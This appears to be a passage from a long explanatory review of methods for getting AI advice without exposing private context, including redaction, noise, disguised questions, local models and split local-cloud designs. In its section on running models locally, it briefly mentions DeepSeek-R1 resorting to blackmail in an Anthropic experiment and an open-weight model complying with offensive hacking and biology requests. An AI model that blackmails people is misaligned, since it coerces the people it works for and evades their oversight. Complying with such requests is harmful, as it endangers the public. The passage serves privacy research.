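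Zhou and colleagues asked the models to make this prediction, and most of the versions the models proposed revealed more than the one the search had found for GPT-5. The models tended to generalise details they could have removed. On the legal questions, GPT-4.1 proposed removing none of the 402 spans, although the search had removed 401 of them without changing GPT-4.1's answers. On the medical questions, GPT-5 proposed removing 55%, whereas the search removed 96%.

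Another option is to let the user decide. Rescriber, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers, uses a small model to help users cut down their own prompts. But Zhou and colleagues caution that the result then depends on what "feels safe" to the user, with no guarantee that the answer will still be good.

#### Can an attacker fill in the blanks?

The researchers also asked two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to recover the hidden spans from the redacted messages. Depending on the dataset, the attackers recovered 3% to 8% of the removed spans and 6% to 15% of the generalised ones. On WildChat, redaction cut the success rate of an attacker's first guess from 90% to zero for names and from 85% to 8% for occupations.

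These low rates are encouraging, but the attackers had a hard task because they had to reproduce the original words exactly from a single message, with no other information about the sender. Someone who worked out that a message came from a nurse at a large hospital in Leeds would have failed this test but still learned a good deal. Anonymising gave little protection against the models that Staab and colleagues tested, which only had to infer facts about the writer.

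Generalising may also look riskier here than it is. The search generalised only the spans it couldn't remove, which were mostly ones the answer depended on. Such details may be easier to guess from the surrounding text, whether they are generalised or removed.

### Why identifying details are easy to spare

Because of how the researchers chose and scored the questions, the 85.7% figure doesn't show that a good model hardly needs to know anything about its user.

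Zhou and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if all nine models, including one with half a billion parameters, answered it correctly five times out of five. This ensures that any later error comes from the redaction, but it also selects questions that are easy or that the models may have memorised. GPT-5 still chose the right answers on MedQA after the search had removed 709 of the 743 health details. A doctor could hardly diagnose a patient from a description with nearly all the symptoms blanked out, so GPT-5 probably relied on the answer options, the remaining text or its memory of the questions. Zhou and colleagues advise future researchers to consider whether models have seen the test questions in training. The search also stops at the first version that passes, so a model has several chances to pass by a lucky guess.

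For the chatbot messages, the standard was the model's own reply to the full prompt, so the test measures whether a detail affected the answer, not whether it should have. If a user with a heart condition asks for a training plan and gets a generic one that ignores the condition, removing the condition from the prompt doesn't change the reply, and the redacted version passes.

The study is therefore good evidence that advisors can usually do without identifying details. It provides little evidence about the facts that decide a question, so it is compatible with the large losses in LexPilot, where those facts were missing. The property office can ask whether to renew a lease without naming the plant, the town or the landlord, but leaving out the closure changes the answer.

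### When the task needs the missing words

Earlier research had shown that redaction harms performance much more on some tasks than on others. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) replaced names, places, organisations, dates and similar items with generic labels. They repeated some of the tests, leaving in the kinds of detail that the task required. The table gives the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the three models they tested.

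| Task | Original | Everything redacted | Needed details left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 95.8% | 95.5% | not tested |
| Extract an answer from a text | 65.8% | 57.8% | not tested |
| Reason about figures in a text | 92.1% | 54.2% | 79.3% |
| Solve a school maths problem | 96.9% | 44.6% | 90.1% |
| Work out a date | 92.8% | 40.6% | 86.3% |
| Track seven objects as people swap them | 100% | 4.8% | 93% |

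Redaction barely affected the film reviews, because the opinion is spread over the whole text. The swapping puzzle became almost impossible, because redaction gave every person the same label. Numbered placeholders would probably have solved much of that problem, but they can't help a model work out a date when the date is missing.

Redaction still makes answers less accurate, even with newer models and better placeholders. Deußer and colleagues tested five models on eleven benchmarks using numbered placeholders. Scores on medical exam questions fell by 3 to 7 points. All five models did much worse at finding answers in retrieved documents, the test closest to what an agent does with an organisation's files, and GPT-4o mini dropped from 0.80 to 0.32. Replacing amounts of money could reverse an answer. One model was told that the euro had gone from one masked dollar price to another and concluded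 that it had fallen, but it had actually risen from $1.36 to $1.40. The number of details replaced did not predict how much a benchmark's scores would fall.

Deußer and colleagues also found that stronger models lost more points, which seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, but the losses were similar as a share of the original scores. Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average, or about 10% of its original score, while the weakest model, Teuken-7B, lost 2.3 points, or about 8%. This study therefore shows little difference in how well strong and weak models cope.

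Redaction barely affects performance in some legal and medical tasks. Saha and colleagues trained small models to predict from a case's text whether a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The best model scored 0.86 on the original texts and between 0.84 and 0.86 on redacted ones, although the originals contained 86 private details on average. The outcome of a case probably depends on what happened to someone and hardly at all on their name. Redaction also had little effect on sorting a doctor's remarks by purpose, but neither task involves advising anyone.

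Hu and colleagues come closer to measuring how much redaction worsens advice. In their 160 prompts, every indirectly identifying detail, such as an age, income or diagnosis, was also relevant to the request. A model scored each version of a prompt from 0 to 1 on whether it could still support essentially the same useful advice as the original.

| Version of the prompt | Usefulness | Hidden values that strong attackers recovered |
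|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 77–79% |
| Details generalised | 0.43 | 0% |
| Details replaced with placeholders | 0.23 | 0% |
| Details replaced with random ones of the same kind | 0.19 | 5–6% |

Two authors also scored a sample of the prompts without knowing the model's ratings. They too found the generalised version clearly the most useful of the three disguised versions, at 0.49.

The final deletion step reduced the score of Hu and colleagues' system from 0.97 to zero on a test that required exact values. Before that step, the system had seemed to preserve nearly all of the prompts' usefulness, but much of that apparent usefulness had come from secrets that the software had failed to remove.

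These prompts were designed as a worst case. In a second set, only about 40% of the sensitive details mattered to the request, and the generalised prompts averaged 0.57, ranging from 0.93 for banking to 0.35 for travel. Medicine scored only 0.37, probably because details such as illnesses, drugs and allergies are both private and essential.

Zhou and colleagues found that removing a detail was usually enough, but here generalising it worked about twice as well as removing it, probably because most of the details in Hu and colleagues' prompts affected the advice. An advisor told only that a patient is in their sixties can still suggest suitable exercise, but "[AGE1]" is no help. It therefore seems best to remove details that only identify someone and generalise those that the advice depends on. A tool that redacts by category can't make this distinction, because whether a detail such as age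 matters depends on the prompt.

### Adding noise instead

Another family of methods changes the text at random. Most rely on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any output can reveal about the input. For any two possible inputs x and x′, and any output y, the method must satisfy

P(y given x) ≤ e^ε × P(y given x′),

where ε is called the privacy budget. With a small budget, every output is nearly as likely under one secret as under another, so a reader learns little, but the text is also noisier.

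One way to redact text is to replace sensitive words with similar ones. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) treats rare words as sensitive. For each one, the software lists words with similar meanings, scores them by closeness, adds random noise to the scores and substitutes the highest-scoring word. A smaller privacy budget means more noise, which makes it more likely that the new word won't fit.

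*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) scrambles individual characters instead. In tests on emails and clinical notes, models reconstructed personal details from the noisy text about as rarely as random words, but reconstructed ordinary words much more often, probably because context helps a reader repair a misspelt common word but not a phone number. The method needs no detector, so it avoids missed detections. However, a dose may be as hard to reconstruct as a phone number, and the advice may depend on the dose.

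The random replacements that Hu and colleagues tested give a rough idea of how much usefulness is lost, although the method was cruder than a carefully set privacy budget. Prompts with random replacements were slightly less useful than prompts with placeholders, and they leaked more. Random replacements can also introduce false details, which placeholders don't. If the software changes a patient's age from 67 to 31, the advisor will base its advice on the wrong age, because nothing in the prompt marks it as false.

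The lease example shows that noise can be an expensive way to keep a secret. Suppose the directors tell the advisor their decision, but the message is false one time in four. Each message is then three times as likely under one decision as under the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Hearing "closing" raises a listener's estimate of the closure risk from 20% to 43%. The advisor recommends renewal only when it hears "staying", and the expected value is 0.95 million, compared with 0.6 million if the directors say nothing.

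A warning designed for this decision, with the same 43% ceiling, would be worth 1.07 million because its only errors are false alarms. The random message produces false alarms too, but in a quarter of closure cases it also wrongly indicates to the advisor that the plant is staying, so the firm renews the lease and loses 5 million.

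## Can an advisor help without being told the real situation?

As the redacted letter about the Dunmore lease showed, hiding names can still leave the task intent visible, meaning what the asker is trying to do. To hide the intent, the asker has to change the question, and can do so by degrees:

- **A vaguer detail:** "How do we ask for a short extension on one of our sites?"
- **A general description:** "How should a firm approach a lease on a site it may not need for long?"
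- **A conditional question:** "What should we do about the lease if the plant stays open, and what if it closes?"
- **A disguised problem:** "A theatre has to book a hall before it knows whether its show will run. Should it book?"

Redaction tools already do the first when they generalise a prompt span by span. The other three change the question itself. A question further down the list looks less like the real one, but it doesn't always reveal less or get a worse answer.

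### General descriptions

In *Can LLMs get help from other LLMs without revealing private information?*, Hartmann, Tran and colleagues (2024) had a small model that can run on a phone ask a much larger one for help with problems it couldn't share. The small model wrote its request in one of three ways, and the large model replied with eight worked examples, which the small model used to solve the original problem. To measure leakage, the researchers tested how often the large model's side could match an original problem to the one request, out of 100, that came from it.

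The table gives the results for school maths problems. Scores are a percentage of what the large model achieved when it saw the problem.

| What the small model sent | Score | Requests matched to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | – |
| A general description | 37% | 16% |
| A new problem of the same kind | 46% | 5% |
| The original with names and numbers replaced | 56% | 54% |

The general description helped least, and it leaked more than a newly invented problem. The small model often couldn't describe a problem in general terms, so it retold it in detail. Current small models would probably do better, but describing a problem well always takes some of the understanding the asker hopes to get. Replacing the details gave the best answers, but the sentences kept their structure and style, which made them easy to match. When the small model blended two private problems into its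 new ones, only 3% of requests matched, and the score did not fall.

Another approach splits one revealing question into several general ones. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local vs. External*, trained a local model to do this for biomedical and legal questions. A second model tried to reconstruct the original question, and the local model learned to make that harder. In one example, a researcher wants to know how a signalling pathway called Wnt works in cartilage cells. The local model sends a cloud model three textbook questions about how cells break down proteins, switch on genes and move proteins into the nucleus, then combines the answers.

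This method closed 44% to 58% of the gap between the local model working alone and the cloud model seeing the full question, measured by overlap with a reference answer. An attacker who had to pick the question's true source from a list of candidates still chose correctly in 11% to 23% of cases, only slightly less often than with the four older methods tested. The Wnt example suggests why. The cloud model mentioned Wnt as an illustration in its answer to the first general question, so it was already close to the secret.

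### Asking about every case

A conditional question asks for advice on each possible state of the secret. The firm with the lease asks what to do if the plant stays open and what to do if it closes. The directors follow the answer that applies, so the firm gets the full 1.6 million, as it did with the advisor's rule for when to renew. Any partial warning is worth less, because an advisor that hears only a warning has to make the final choice without knowing the secret.

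A conditional question hides the secret only if the firm asks such questions routinely, about every lease and not just when a plant may close. The same is true of a confidentiality label, which also has to be used routinely.

Even if a firm routinely asks about hypothetical cases, the details of a question can reveal which one is real. "If we close in March, after the audit" describes a plan rather than a possibility. Follow-up requests are riskier, because asking for a letter giving the landlord notice reveals which case applies. To avoid that, the firm would have to ask for the letters for both cases and discard one.

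The number of cases also doubles with each hidden yes-or-no fact. If the directors are also hiding whether a buyer is in talks for the firm and whether the firm can afford a deposit, there are eight combinations. With ten such facts there would be 1,024. Many of these may share an answer. If the firm should let the lease lapse whenever the plant is closing, the eight combinations need only five answers, one for closure and four for staying open. But somebody still has to know which facts matter before asking.

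### Solving a different problem

A disguised problem keeps the structure of the real one but changes its subject. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Encryption*, trained a small local model to do this. The local model might turn a patient's blood glucose record into an air pollution record, send it to a cloud model with a question about the trend, and translate the answer back into medical terms. On two sets of maths problems, the cloud model answered 83% and 84% of the disguised questions correctly. When the questions were disguised by replacing words at random or by rule, it answered at most 24% correctly.

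However, the disguise was weak because the rewritten maths problems shared most of their words with the originals and the numbers went to the provider unchanged. Chen and colleagues offer a proof that the provider learns nothing about the original subject, but it holds only if the numbers are unrelated to that subject. Readings typical of a diabetic patient, for example, may look odd when presented as air pollution measurements.

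*Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) goes further with a system called PriCon. The paper divides task intent into two parts, either of which can be secret: the context, or real-world setting, and the operation, or the calculation or decision the user wants.

In their main example, a regional health authority has to share scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Removing the hospitals' names and all the quantities still leaves a request about hospitals running short of supplies, which could reveal an outbreak. PriCon's local model therefore rewrites the task in stages:

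1. It reduces the task to abstract mathematics. Hospitals become "demand groups" and supplies become "resources".
2. If only the context is secret, it adds a new story, in which a data centre shares computer chips among jobs that train AI models.
3. If the operation is secret too, it first changes the mathematics, so that sharing out supplies becomes finding the cheapest path through a graph. The story is then about routing messages through a communication network.

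The two problems in the third stage are equivalent. Suppose three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units of a supply, with priority weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 10 units are in stock. Each layer of the network stands for a hospital, and each point in a layer stands for the total number of units handed out so far. A link from one layer to the next represents the number of units given to that hospital, and its value is the weighted harm from the hospital's remaining shortage.

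If harm grows with the square of the shortage, the route with the least total harm goes from 0 to 6, then 8, then 10. Its total harm is 0.5 × 2² + 0.3 × 3² + 0.2 × 5² = 9.7. The steps between the totals, 6, 2 and 2, are the numbers of units the hospitals should get.

The cloud model receives a routing problem with placeholders instead of these numbers, and returns a method or some code for finding the cheapest route. The local model runs that with the real figures and converts the route back into an allocation. Before each message goes out, a local check looks for leaks and confirms that the system can translate the answer back. If the local model can't carry out the method, it sends a request for help that also describes the problem as a routing problem.

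### Did the disguise hold?

Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks, including logic puzzles, budgets, office planning and Python programming. They compared it with removing sensitive values and with decoy queries, which hide the real request among plausible false ones. The cloud model then guessed the user's intent from everything it had received. The table shows how often its first guess was right, with ranges across three local models.

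| What the cloud model received | Context | Operation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original task | 94–98% | 95–99% | 95–98% |
| The task without sensitive values | 93–96% | 95–99% | 93–96% |
| The task among 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 6–7% |
| The task among 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 3–4% |
| PriCon, hiding the context | 0% | 31–59% | 0% |
| PriCon, hiding both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing sensitive values did almost nothing to hide the intent. Decoys helped a good deal, but the real request was still among those sent. Even with 20 decoys, the cloud model identified the operation within five guesses in 46% to 68% of cases. When PriCon hid both parts, the model identified it within five guesses in at most 2% of cases.

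The zeros probably overstate the protection, because a false story misleads an observer only if the observer believes it. When PriCon sent the abstract mathematics without a story, the cloud model's first guess was right up to 3% of the time, and one of its five guesses was right up to 10% of the time. A provider that knew about the technique could ignore the story and do at least that well. It would also know whose account sent the request, and might be suspicious if a health authority suddenly asked for help with network routing.

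The system solved every part of every task, but so did all the other methods, including direct consultation, so the test was too easy to show whether disguise makes answers worse. The help was necessary, because Wang and colleagues had kept only tasks that all three local models failed alone. However, a program can check the answers to these tasks, and one of the "local" models, GPT-4o mini, is itself a cloud model.

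PriCon used 2.0 to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task, about three to five times as many as direct consultation. It also took six or seven exchanges instead of one. Hiding a task among 20 decoys took over 11 million tokens.

A second example in the paper raises doubts about how much the cloud model contributes. The original task is a logic puzzle about five neighbours, their floors, pets and jobs. To hide the operation, PriCon turns it into planning a menu on a board of cards, where each card is a possible state of the kitchen. According to the request, the board already excludes every forbidden combination, so the cloud model never sees the clues and can offer only a general way to search the board. The local side must turn the clues into a board and then search it correctly. Many small models and ordinary programs can do that, but then the user gets a textbook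 method from the cloud, which is much less than most people want from an advisor.

### Planning without reading the files

An agent usually has to decide which files to open and what to do with them, and the cloud model normally reads the files to make those decisions. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) instead gives the cloud model a sanitised representation of the local environment.

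Software on the user's side first works out what each file is and what it is useful for. It then removes names, passwords and other identifiers, replaces exact sizes and dates with labels such as "medium" and "recent", and puts the result into a fixed format. A confidential specification might become "artifact_17", a restricted, medium-sized document that contains tables and dates and is suitable for comparison. The cloud model also receives links between these objects, such as one depending on another.

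From this description, the cloud model writes a plan using a fixed list of operations. If a developer wants to compare the security of the login and payment code, the plan may include an audit of each module and then a comparison. Local software checks every step, runs it on the real files and sanitises the results before returning them.

Yu and colleagues tested PlanTwin on 60 invented tasks in ten fields, scoring each plan from 0 to 1 by how well its operations matched the expected ones. Kimi K2.5's plans scored 0.81 with PlanTwin and 0.84 when the model was given all the details. The best of six small local models scored 0.57. Redacted text gave the highest score, 0.89, but exposed 16.5% of sensitive items, including most of the secrets in program code, while PlanTwin exposed none. PlanTwin lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score more, from 0.83 to 0.69.

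Vague labels can identify a file when there are enough of them. In a separate test, an attacker who knew 15 candidate files had to say which one a description referred to. The attacker was right 34% of the time when given only the type of file, and 94% of the time when given all the labels.

PlanTwin therefore gives each object a disclosure budget. Revealing its type uses 0.5 points, its role 2 and each link to another object 3. When an object reaches its limit, the local software reveals nothing more about it. The budget tracks disclosure across a whole session, which redacting each message separately can't do. But the point values are rough judgements, and Yu and colleagues did not repeat the identification test with the budget on, so they haven't shown how much it helps.

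Cutting the disclosure budget to a quarter lowered plan quality from 0.80 to 0.51. When the system worked through 58 tasks in a row without resetting, it used up the budgets in all ten fields. Average quality hardly changed, but it fell from 0.75 to 0.52 on coding tasks, which repeatedly used the same files. An organisation that uses an agent every day would have to choose between resetting the budgets, which lets disclosure build up again, and giving the planner less and less information about the organisation's files. The pattern of links can also reveal what kind of project it is, and Yu and colleagues don't think they can prevent this without making the plans worse.

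PlanTwin suits tasks whose steps can be chosen without reading the content. For the lease, the planner could suggest comparing the contract with the firm's five-year plan. A program on the firm's own machines would then have to read both and decide whether to renew.

### When the details are the problem

Yang and Iqbal point out that the private details that contribute most to an answer are also the riskiest to change. Disguise avoids this difficulty when a formula captures everything that matters. In the hospital example, the best allocation depends only on needs, weights and stock, so changing the setting doesn't affect it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit questions of knowledge, such as what a particular drug does. A question about a drug's side effects has to identify the drug, so it can't be recast as a question about a network.

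Personnel disputes are harder still. Suppose a manager wants to dismiss an employee for missing deadlines, but the employee complained about safety two weeks before the first warning. A general question about poor performance leaves out the complaint, which may decide whether the dismissal is lawful. In a conditional question, the manager would include the complaint only if they already saw that it mattered. Retelling the story as a quarrel between a coach and a player changes which laws and customs apply, so the advice may not fit the workplace.

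Negotiations have the same problem. The firm can disguise the details when it asks what a lease is worth, but advice on what to offer next depends on what the landlord said last time, how they said it and what they probably suspect. Telling the advisor all that reveals most of the real situation.

Nobody seems to have tested disguised questions on disputes or negotiations. The nearest evidence is a test by Chen and colleagues in which the cloud model judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 56% of the time on disguised texts, where guessing would give about 33%, and over 80% of the time on disguised maths. The language test is designed to be hard, so the disguise may not explain the whole difference. Still, changing the subject plausibly lowers accuracy more when the answer depends on what the words mean.

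Part of such a problem may still be safe to share. The manager can ask the cloud model what makes a dismissal look like retaliation and check the answer against the employee's file. The answer would probably mention recent complaints, and the manager would see the risk without describing the case. This works only if the manager, or a model allowed to read the file, can tell which parts of the general answer apply.

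## What is gained and lost by keeping the advisor on local machines?

A firm can run the advisor on its own machines instead of disguising its question. The directors could then show it the closure plan, the lease and every letter from the landlord without sending any of them to an outside provider.

Keeping the advisor on local machines requires an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which receives the context just as any other cloud provider would, so the firm has to run the model itself to keep the context local. The quality of the advice then depends on how good the open models are and how large a model the firm's machines can hold.

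### How far behind are the open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how long ago a closed model first matched the best open one, using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models, which matters to firms that won't use a Chinese model.

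Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of roughly four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are.

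None of these comparisons measures advice. For someone with an unusual problem, three months is probably an optimistic estimate.

### What fits on a laptop?

Few firms can run the best open model. It has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, about 12 times the memory of a laptop with 128 gigabytes. A smaller model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need about 550 gigabytes at the same compression. One large server with several data-centre chips can hold that, but an office computer can't.

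Models that fit on a laptop have improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the top score on one index of general ability rose from 10 to 47, although the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes.

The clearest estimate of how far local models lag behind the best closed models is older, from August 2025. Epoch AI found then that a model running on one top gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500, could match the best models of 6 to 12 months before. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science in July 2025, about what OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch AI warned that the practical lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.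 An ordinary office laptop has less memory than either of these machines, so the models it can run are presumably further behind.

### A weaker advisor that knows the facts

A firm that chooses a local model gets a less capable advisor but can tell it more. The LexPilot results suggest that this can be a good trade, since Gemini 3.8 Flash with the client's complete account predicted the verdicts better than Claude Opus 5 did without the decisive facts. Neither model is local, but the comparison shows that having the right facts can matter more than a moderate difference in ability.

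The lease gives a way to work out how much error is tolerable. Suppose that the directors tell a local advisor their decision, and that it gives the wrong recommendation in a share e of cases, whether or not the plant is closing. A right answer is worth 1.6 million on average. A wrong one earns nothing if the plant is staying and loses 5 million if it is closing, an average of −1.0 million. The local advisor's expected value is therefore

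1.6 × (1 − e) − 1.0 × e = 1.6 − 2.6e million.

The local advisor beats an uninformed but faultless cloud advisor, worth 0.6 million, as long as the local advisor's error rate, e, is below about 38%. A faultless cloud advisor that knows everything is worth 1.6 − 4q million, where q is the chance of a leak. The local advisor beats that one if e is less than about 1.5q. If the directors think a leak has a 10% chance, they should accept a local advisor that errs in up to about 15% of cases.

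A good local model would probably err much less often than that on a question as simple as this lease. It might not on a complicated tax question, and the user may have no way to tell. The calculation also assumes that nothing leaks from the local machine.

### Which leaks does local running prevent?

Running the model locally keeps the context from the provider and from anyone who could get it through the provider, such as the plaintiffs suing OpenAI or the buyer of a bankrupt provider. But a court could still order the firm to produce its chat logs, and the firm now has to protect those logs from theft.

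Running the assistant locally does not remove the dangers from colleagues and prompt injection, because they depend on what it can read and send, not on where it runs. Even an ordinary web search may reveal a secret, because the search company receives the query.

The model's own conduct is still a risk. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's experiment, is open-weight. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no lab can enforce safeguards on a model once people have downloaded it. In the test it describes, the model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or biology tasks with potential for misuse. The test covered harmful requests, not how a model handles its user's secrets. Still, a firm that runs its own model has to replace whatever monitoring the provider would have done.

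A local model without tools or network access avoids most of these problems. It can read only the files the user gives it and can't send anything out. For a single sensitive decision, such as the lease, such a model may be all the directors need.

### Letting the local model write the question

Many designs try to get help from a stronger model without giving it the private material. PriCon and PlanTwin, which send a disguised problem and a description of the files respectively, both divide the work in this way. An earlier and simpler design comes from Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*:

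1. A local model reads the user's message and writes a new prompt without the private details.
2. The cloud model answers that prompt.
3. The local model combines the answer with the original message to produce the reply.

In one example, a user wants help with an email applying for a job at Wipro in Noida. The local model asks the cloud model for a formal email to a company's human resources department about an opening in operations. The cloud provider still learns that someone is applying for a job, but not the employer or the city.

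Li and colleagues tested this on 237 real messages to chatbots, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the local model and GPT-4o mini in the cloud. A judge model rated the reply at least as good as ChatGPT's original one in 85.5% of cases, and the prompts revealed 7.5% of the private items. The cloud bill for the whole set rose from 6.3 to 7.6 cents because the answers were longer, even though the prompts were shorter.

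Those figures made the idea look promising in 2024, but the cloud model's help added only four points to the 81.5% that the local model scored when it answered alone and sent nothing to anyone. Such a small difference is hard to rely on because the judge agreed with human raters in only about two-thirds of the cases checked.

#### A later test

In *P2Skill*, Ryu, Park and colleagues (2026) retested PAPILLON alongside their own more elaborate design. In P2Skill, a local model splits a request into parts and marks those that contain personal information. It sends unmarked parts to the cloud as they are. It answers some of the marked parts itself and rewrites others. A separate program blocks any rewritten part that still contains a recognisable identifier, such as a phone number. The local model then assembles the final reply and puts the private details back.

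The table shows results for 600 real messages, with GPT-4o as the cloud model. "Quality" is the share of replies that a judge model rated no worse than GPT-4o's reply to the full message. "Leaked" is the share of listed private items that reached the cloud.

| Local model | Alone: quality | P2Skill: quality | P2Skill: leaked | PAPILLON: quality | PAPILLON: leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (e2B) | 87.7% | 69.0% | 15.6% | 87.0% | 78.8% |
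| Qwen3.5 (2B) | 84.3% | 68.2% | 27.3% | 68.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 65.7% | 60.2% | 28.3% | 24.2% | 26.3% |

PAPILLON leaked far more than in the original study, probably in large part because these local models were smaller or different. Every local model also did better alone than with either system. Ryu and colleagues had planned to test whether P2Skill would preserve quality more often than Gemma alone, but Gemma alone did so more often, and the difference was statistically significant. Splitting up and rewriting a request can lose information that the cloud model's greater ability doesn't make up for.

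Cloud help could still be useful. Ryu and colleagues did not select requests that were too hard for the local models, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so a difficult legal question put to a current cloud model might give a different result. But for everyday requests, the study suggests trying the local model first.

One variant of P2Skill followed a simple rule, keeping the whole request local if it detected anything personal and otherwise sending it to the cloud unchanged. With Gemma and Llama, this variant had a better combined score for quality and privacy than the full system. The rule still depends on detecting personal information, and P2Skill's protection varied by model. On a set of synthetic prompts, it failed to protect 66% of the identifiers with Llama but leaked none with Gemma.

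### Keeping long documents at home

When the question concerns a long document, the local model can read it while the cloud model directs the work. In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) first let the two models simply chat. This worked only moderately well, because small models are bad at following complicated instructions and at handling long texts, and the cloud model asked the local one to do both. Splitting multi-part instructions into separate ones improved a small model's performance by 56 points.

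They therefore developed a more structured exchange, Minions. The cloud model sees the question but not the document. It writes a short program that cuts the document into chunks and pairs each chunk with a simple instruction, such as "find the total revenue for 2015". The program runs on the local machine, where the local model carries out the instructions in parallel and gives no answer for chunks with nothing relevant. The cloud model receives the answers, each with an explanation and a supporting quotation, and then either answers the question or starts another round.

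The table gives average results on questions about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the local model.

| Who did the work | Correct answers | Cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading everything | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| Llama alone | 44.4% | none |
| Both, in free conversation | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| Both, using Minions | 70.9% | $0.042 |

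Minions achieved 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at 18% of the cloud cost, not counting local hardware and electricity. The local model gained far more from the cloud model's help in Minions than in the tests of PAPILLON, perhaps because it handled long documents so poorly on its own.

The models are now old, and newer local ones may need less direction. The more lasting problem is that Minions is a way to save money, and Narayan and colleagues did not address privacy. Most of the document stays on the local machine, but the passages relevant to the question go to the cloud. If the property office asks whether to renew the lease, the cloud model might request any mention of future plans for the site. The local model would then send back the sentence about the closure, with a quotation from the board's paper, and the provider would have the secret.

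### Sending only what an errand needs

An agent with a memory may add private details that the user didn't mention. Suppose that someone with toothache asks a local agent to find a dentist. To be helpful, the agent may send the cloud model the user's home address, insurance number, calendar and previous dentist. Seeam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVSCOPE*, designed software that checks each such message before it leaves the device:

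1. It picks out the separate pieces of information and notes whether each came from the current request or from memory.
2. It stores exact identifiers, such as the insurance number, in a table on the device.
3. A local model judges which remaining pieces the cloud model needs. It withholds details from earlier tasks unless the user has referred to them.
4. It makes the needed pieces less specific, so an address might become a neighbourhood and "tooth pain" a "dental concern".
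5. The cloud model returns a list of dentists, and the local agent ranks them using the real address and calendar.

To set the level of detail in step 4, the designers try the vaguest version on sample tasks and add detail until the cloud model gives a usable answer. They do this once for each kind of task, so the software doesn't have to experiment with a real user's secrets. This is a practical way to apply the rule of disclosing the least that achieves a given utility.

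Seeam and colleagues tested PrivScope on 100 invented medical-booking tasks. An attacker model recovered 64.3% of the private values from unprotected messages and 23.1% from protected ones. Facts from the user's stored profile, such as their name and insurance number, no longer leaked. With PrivScope, task success fell from 87% to 82% for GPT-4o mini and from 89% to 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Microsoft's redaction tool Presidio lowered it to 73% and 63%, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave general advice instead of naming providers, with or without protection.

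Checking took about three seconds per task on a MacBook with 16 gigabytes of memory. The cloud cost was 12 cents per thousand tasks with GPT-4o mini and 53 cents with Gemini.

With PrivScope, 88% of tasks still revealed at least one sensitive fact, compared with 96% without it. The average share of sensitive facts revealed fell from 81% to 56%. PrivScope was much better at holding back what the agent had added from memory than at shortening what the user had typed. This is useful, but it wouldn't help much if the secret was in the request itself. The design also assumes that the cloud provider may try to learn from the data it receives but won't attack the device, and it doesn't address prompt injection.

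Finding a dentist suits this method because the cloud model only has to suggest candidates. For the lease, a local model would have to identify the closure as information the cloud model needs to make a recommendation. PrivScope could then only make that fact vaguer, which would lose as much value as the directors' warning that "needs may change" did.

### When two models write one answer

A more ambitious design has a local and a cloud model write every word together. A language model produces text one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. In *cloud-edge collaborative decoding*, the local model has read the private material and the question, while the cloud model has read only the question. The system takes a weighted average of their probabilities:

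P(next token) = 0.3 × P(cloud) + 0.7 × P(local).

*Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used these weights in an August 2026 audit of the method. The local machine can upload its probabilities and let the cloud choose the token. Or the cloud can send its probabilities to the local machine, which chooses the token and reports its choice so that the cloud model can continue.

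The private text never leaves the device in either version, but the exchange still reveals information about it. Suppose the question is which drug to give a patient, and the private notes mention slow breathing and narrow pupils, signs of an opioid overdose. The local model will assign much higher probabilities to "opioid" and the antidote "naloxone" than the cloud model would. A provider that sees those probabilities, or the words the local machine chooses, can work out much of what the notes contain.

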